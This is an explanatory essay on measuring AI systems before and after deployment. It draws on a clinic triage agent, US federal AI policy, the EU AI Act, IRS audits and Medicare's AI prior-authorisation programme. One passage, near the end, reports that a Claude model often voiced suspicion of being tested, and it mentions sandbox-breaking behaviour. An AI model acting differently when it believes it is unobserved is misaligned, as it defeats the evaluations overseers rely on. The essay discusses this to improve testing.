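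Suppose the clinic receives 100 urgent messages a month and its nurses catch 78. The managers think there is a 70% chance that the agent would catch 92 and a 30% chance that it would catch only 50. The table shows the expected number caught:

| Choice | First month | Each later month |
|---|---|---|
| Never deploy | 78 | 78 |
| Deploy now, without testing | 79.4 | 79.4 |
| Test for a month, then use whichever is better | 78 | 87.8 |

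With testing, the clinic catches 1.4 fewer emergencies in the first month and 8.4 more in every month after that. The calculation assumes that the test identifies the better reader and that, without the test, the clinic would never notice a bad agent's misses.

The result depends on how long the test takes. If it took a year and the supplier replaced the agent every year, each agent would be gone by the time its test finished, so the clinic would lose by waiting and gain nothing. An organisation that insists on measurement should therefore set a deadline for finishing it. Waiting is also harder to defend where there would be no service without the agent, such as an inbox that nobody reads at night. Even there, an untested agent could do harm by reassuring a patient who would otherwise have called the out-of-hours number.

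### Learning from a limited release

Many developers would say they learn more from a small release than from any test beforehand, and there is good evidence for this. In Zhou and colleagues' study, real customers wrote differently from simulated ones. A silent trial also can't show whether staff will trust the system too much.

However, measuring an error rate during a release still requires labels, and rare errors take a long time to appear. If the clinic gives the agent 5% of its 200 daily messages, and 2% of those are urgent, the agent will receive about 18 urgent messages in 90 days. Even if it catches all 18, its true miss rate could be about 15%.

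A limited release is a good way to study errors that are frequent, visible and easy to reverse, such as a booking at an awkward time. When errors are hidden and dangerous, the limited release should come after the test, and people should keep checking the cases the agent doesn't flag.

### Tools that are not worth testing

Some tools do too little harm to justify labelling a test set. Suppose the clinic uses a model to suggest titles for the 50 articles a year in its newsletter, and an editor reads every suggestion. A bad title takes the editor a minute to fix. A test set of 300 titles would be equivalent to six years of articles, and labelling it would take longer than correcting all the mistakes.

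This objection seems right, as long as someone sees each error and can easily undo it. But the stakes depend on the use. If staff start using the same model to summarise test results for patients, the editor is no longer there to catch its mistakes. Somebody should write down why a tool is low-stakes and review that reason when its use changes.

The claim that an unmeasured system is unready therefore holds best when the system's errors could do serious harm, would probably go unnoticed, and would no longer be subject to a check that people now perform. The claim is wrong for a newsletter tool and too strong for an agent that works as a second reader.

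### What US agencies have to do

US federal policy comes close to this rule for some systems. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), also called M-25-21, sets requirements for "high-impact" AI. It is a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out White House policy. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision.

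Before deploying such a system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. It must also complete an impact assessment, which compares the expected benefit with the existing process and considers the effects of not using AI. A reviewer who did not help develop the system examines the assessment, and a named official signs to accept the risk.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document these practices. They must safely stop using any high-impact system that doesn't comply, so the memorandum puts the burden of proof on the agency that wants to keep a system running. But it sets no pass mark, so an agency could meet the testing requirement with a small test and a poor score, as long as an official accepted the risk.

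It also allows two exceptions. A pilot is exempt if it is limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies it. The agency must let people opt out where possible and still apply the usual practices where practicable. The chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical work, but must review the waiver every year and publish a summary.

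If an agency can't inspect a vendor's system, it can either query the service itself or give the vendor test data and receive the results. Querying is usually better because the agency can keep the labels and do the scoring. *Memo 25-21* (AGORA's copy, 2025) encourages agencies to check that vendors do not train on known test data. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that other OMB guidance calls for independent evaluations with data the vendor can't access. It also reports that agencies have struggled with early testing, according to GAO, Congress's auditor.

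### What agencies had done by the deadline

Reporters contacted 28 agencies for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The responses and public inventories varied widely:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance and listed one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses and withdrew or retired four others |
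| NASA | Reported that safeguards were in place, but its inventory listed the independent review as incomplete |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one use as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use did not yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, including Microsoft's Copilot, as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Transportation, Commerce | Had published no update |

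Reclassifying a use can be correct, for example when a search tool turns out not to be a principal basis for any decision. But reclassifying is also the easiest way to comply, because it removes the testing requirement.

Homeland Security published its update in July, and FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes several such changes. Customs and Border Protection downgraded an identity app for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot", although it had been operational since September 2025. The agency also retired a tool it had used since 2019 to score how likely immigrants were to abscond. The inventory doesn't show whether testing led to that decision.

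A completed inventory field is also weaker evidence than a test result, because it records only that the agency reports having a practice in place. A patient or traveller can't learn from it how often the system is wrong.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to test them before release, against metrics and thresholds they defined in advance. Article 10 requires the test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also have suitable statistical properties for the groups the system will be used on. Under Article 15, the system must be appropriately accurate throughout its life, and the provider must state its accuracy in the instructions for use.

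The Act lets the provider set the threshold, so a buyer still needs to ask why the provider chose it and how many test cases the declared figure is based on.

These duties do not apply yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, including emergency patient triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws, such as many medical devices. A European clinic that buys a triage agent before the duties apply will have to ask for this evidence in its contract.

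### Missing test records at the US tax agency

Without documentation, it can be hard to establish whether an organisation tested an AI system. In a September 2026 audit, the Treasury's inspector general examined five AI uses at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), according to FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (2026). One had documents describing the test procedures, and the other four had no testing documentation. IRS staff told the auditors that they had checked the quality of the data but had not made documentation a priority.

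Tests may have been run, but without the missing documents, nobody can check what they covered or repeat them after a change. The IRS also told the auditors that it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact uses by November 2026, seven months after OMB's deadline. The memorandum requires these assessments before deployment.

The IRS's chatbots are a clearer example of deployment without adequate measurement. Bramwell's *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?* (2026) reports that the inspector general found the chatbots' performance data unreliable, which limits the agency's ability to tell whether they work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the agency's inventory of AI applications was incomplete, and managers can't schedule tests for applications missing from it.

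### Medicare's AI prior-authorisation programme

In January 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance programme mainly for older people, began requiring advance approval for more than a dozen procedures in six states. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI under a programme called WISeR. A human clinician must review every denial.

EFF, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records. The records it released in September show that Innovaccer, the company responsible for Ohio, warned the government about a month before the launch that its software lacked some functions and had not been fully tested. The government did not delay the launch. Innovaccer planned to approve every request automatically until the software was ready.

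That is direct evidence that one of the six companies launched before testing was complete. The fallback was sensible for patients, because untested software would not refuse their treatment, but it did not prevent other failures. In March, medical providers in Ohio complained of long waits that had left patients in pain.

*New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more pages of records in October. They include government letters to four of the companies. Hanson describes these letters in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. In New Jersey, 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days instead of the permitted three. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. In its letter to the Washington company, the government questioned the company's pattern of denials and mentioned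 blank or incomplete letters.

Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that patients lost necessary care. They also don't give an error rate for the AI, and an accuracy test would have missed most of the problems they describe. A company could judge every request correctly and still fail to send the letter telling the provider its decision. A full rehearsal, from the request to the provider's receipt of the decision, would have been more likely to reveal that failure.

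EFF had asked for any tests of accuracy, bias or invented content. Its list of the released documents doesn't include any such tests, but the list may be incomplete, and the government was still producing records in September.

The published approval rates don't show how many decisions were wrong. In Texas, the company approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after a physician's review, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. So for every 100 requests, physicians approved about 22 of the 38 that had not passed at first. Those 22 may have been mistakes by the software or requests with missing paperwork. The remaining 16 denials and the first 62 approvals may include errors too, but measuring them would require independent labels for a random sample of both.

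### What a pass does not cover

A pass applies to the users, the system and the conditions in the test, and all of these can change after deployment.

Suppose the agent catches 90% of urgent messages from patients writing in their first language and 60% of those from other patients. If one urgent message in ten comes from the second group, overall recall is 87%. If a new housing development raises that share to four in ten, recall falls to 78%, although the agent hasn't changed. Patients can also change how they write. If they learn that the words "chest pain" bring a quick reply, some will use them to get an appointment, and false alarms will rise.

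The supplier may change the model too, sometimes without telling the clinic. A newer model that is better on average can be worse at one task, so the clinic can't assume the new one will pass just because the old one did. Under Vought's memorandum, a change is a "significant modification" if it alters the system's impact enough to make earlier evaluations misleading. That includes using an unchanged system for a new purpose.

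A model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's finding, published in November, that Claude Mythos 5.2 voiced this suspicion more often than other recent Claude models. Anthropic says this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

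Anthropic was concerned about unsafe conduct, such as misusing files or passwords. An agent's suspicion that it is being tested probably matters more for whether it respects limits when it thinks nobody is checking than for whether it reads a date correctly, since it has no obvious reason to read dates worse outside a test. The clinic can make its test less conspicuous by using realistic replacement names and sending test messages at ordinary times through the ordinary route. It can also compare the agent's behaviour in the test with a silent trial on live messages. A large difference would be a warning, although it could also mean the test messages were unrepresentative.

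### When to test again

The clinic should repeat the full test before it gives the agent a new job, as it does when the model, instructions or tools change. It also needs to retest on a schedule, because its patients can change without notice.

Some checks need no labels, such as counting the messages the agent flags each week. Suppose it normally flags 6% of 1,400 messages, or 84. The weekly total will usually fall between about 67 and 101 if only chance affects it. If the agent flags only 50 one week, somebody should find out why. The agent may have become worse, or there may be fewer messages to flag because a flu outbreak has ended. A normal total doesn't prove that the agent is safe, because new misses and new false alarms can cancel out.

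Nurses should label a small random sample of messages every month, including unflagged ones, to track accuracy and recall. The clinic can add these cases to the locked set and retire the oldest, so that after a year the set reflects current patients. Emergencies that the agent missed in use belong in the development set.

Refreshing the cases makes scores harder to compare. If accuracy falls from 92% to 88% after an update, the new agent may be worse or the new messages may be harder. The clinic can tell which is more likely by running the previous version on the new cases. If it also scores 88%, the messages are the likelier cause. If it still scores 92%, the update is the likelier cause, allowing for the usual margin of error.

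The clinic should also decide in advance which results would make it switch the agent off. Vought's memorandum requires agencies to have such a plan for high-impact systems. One trigger could be a recall interval that lies entirely below 90%. Another could be a single missed emergency of a kind that the agent caught in every earlier test. After such a miss, nurses would read every message until somebody found the cause.
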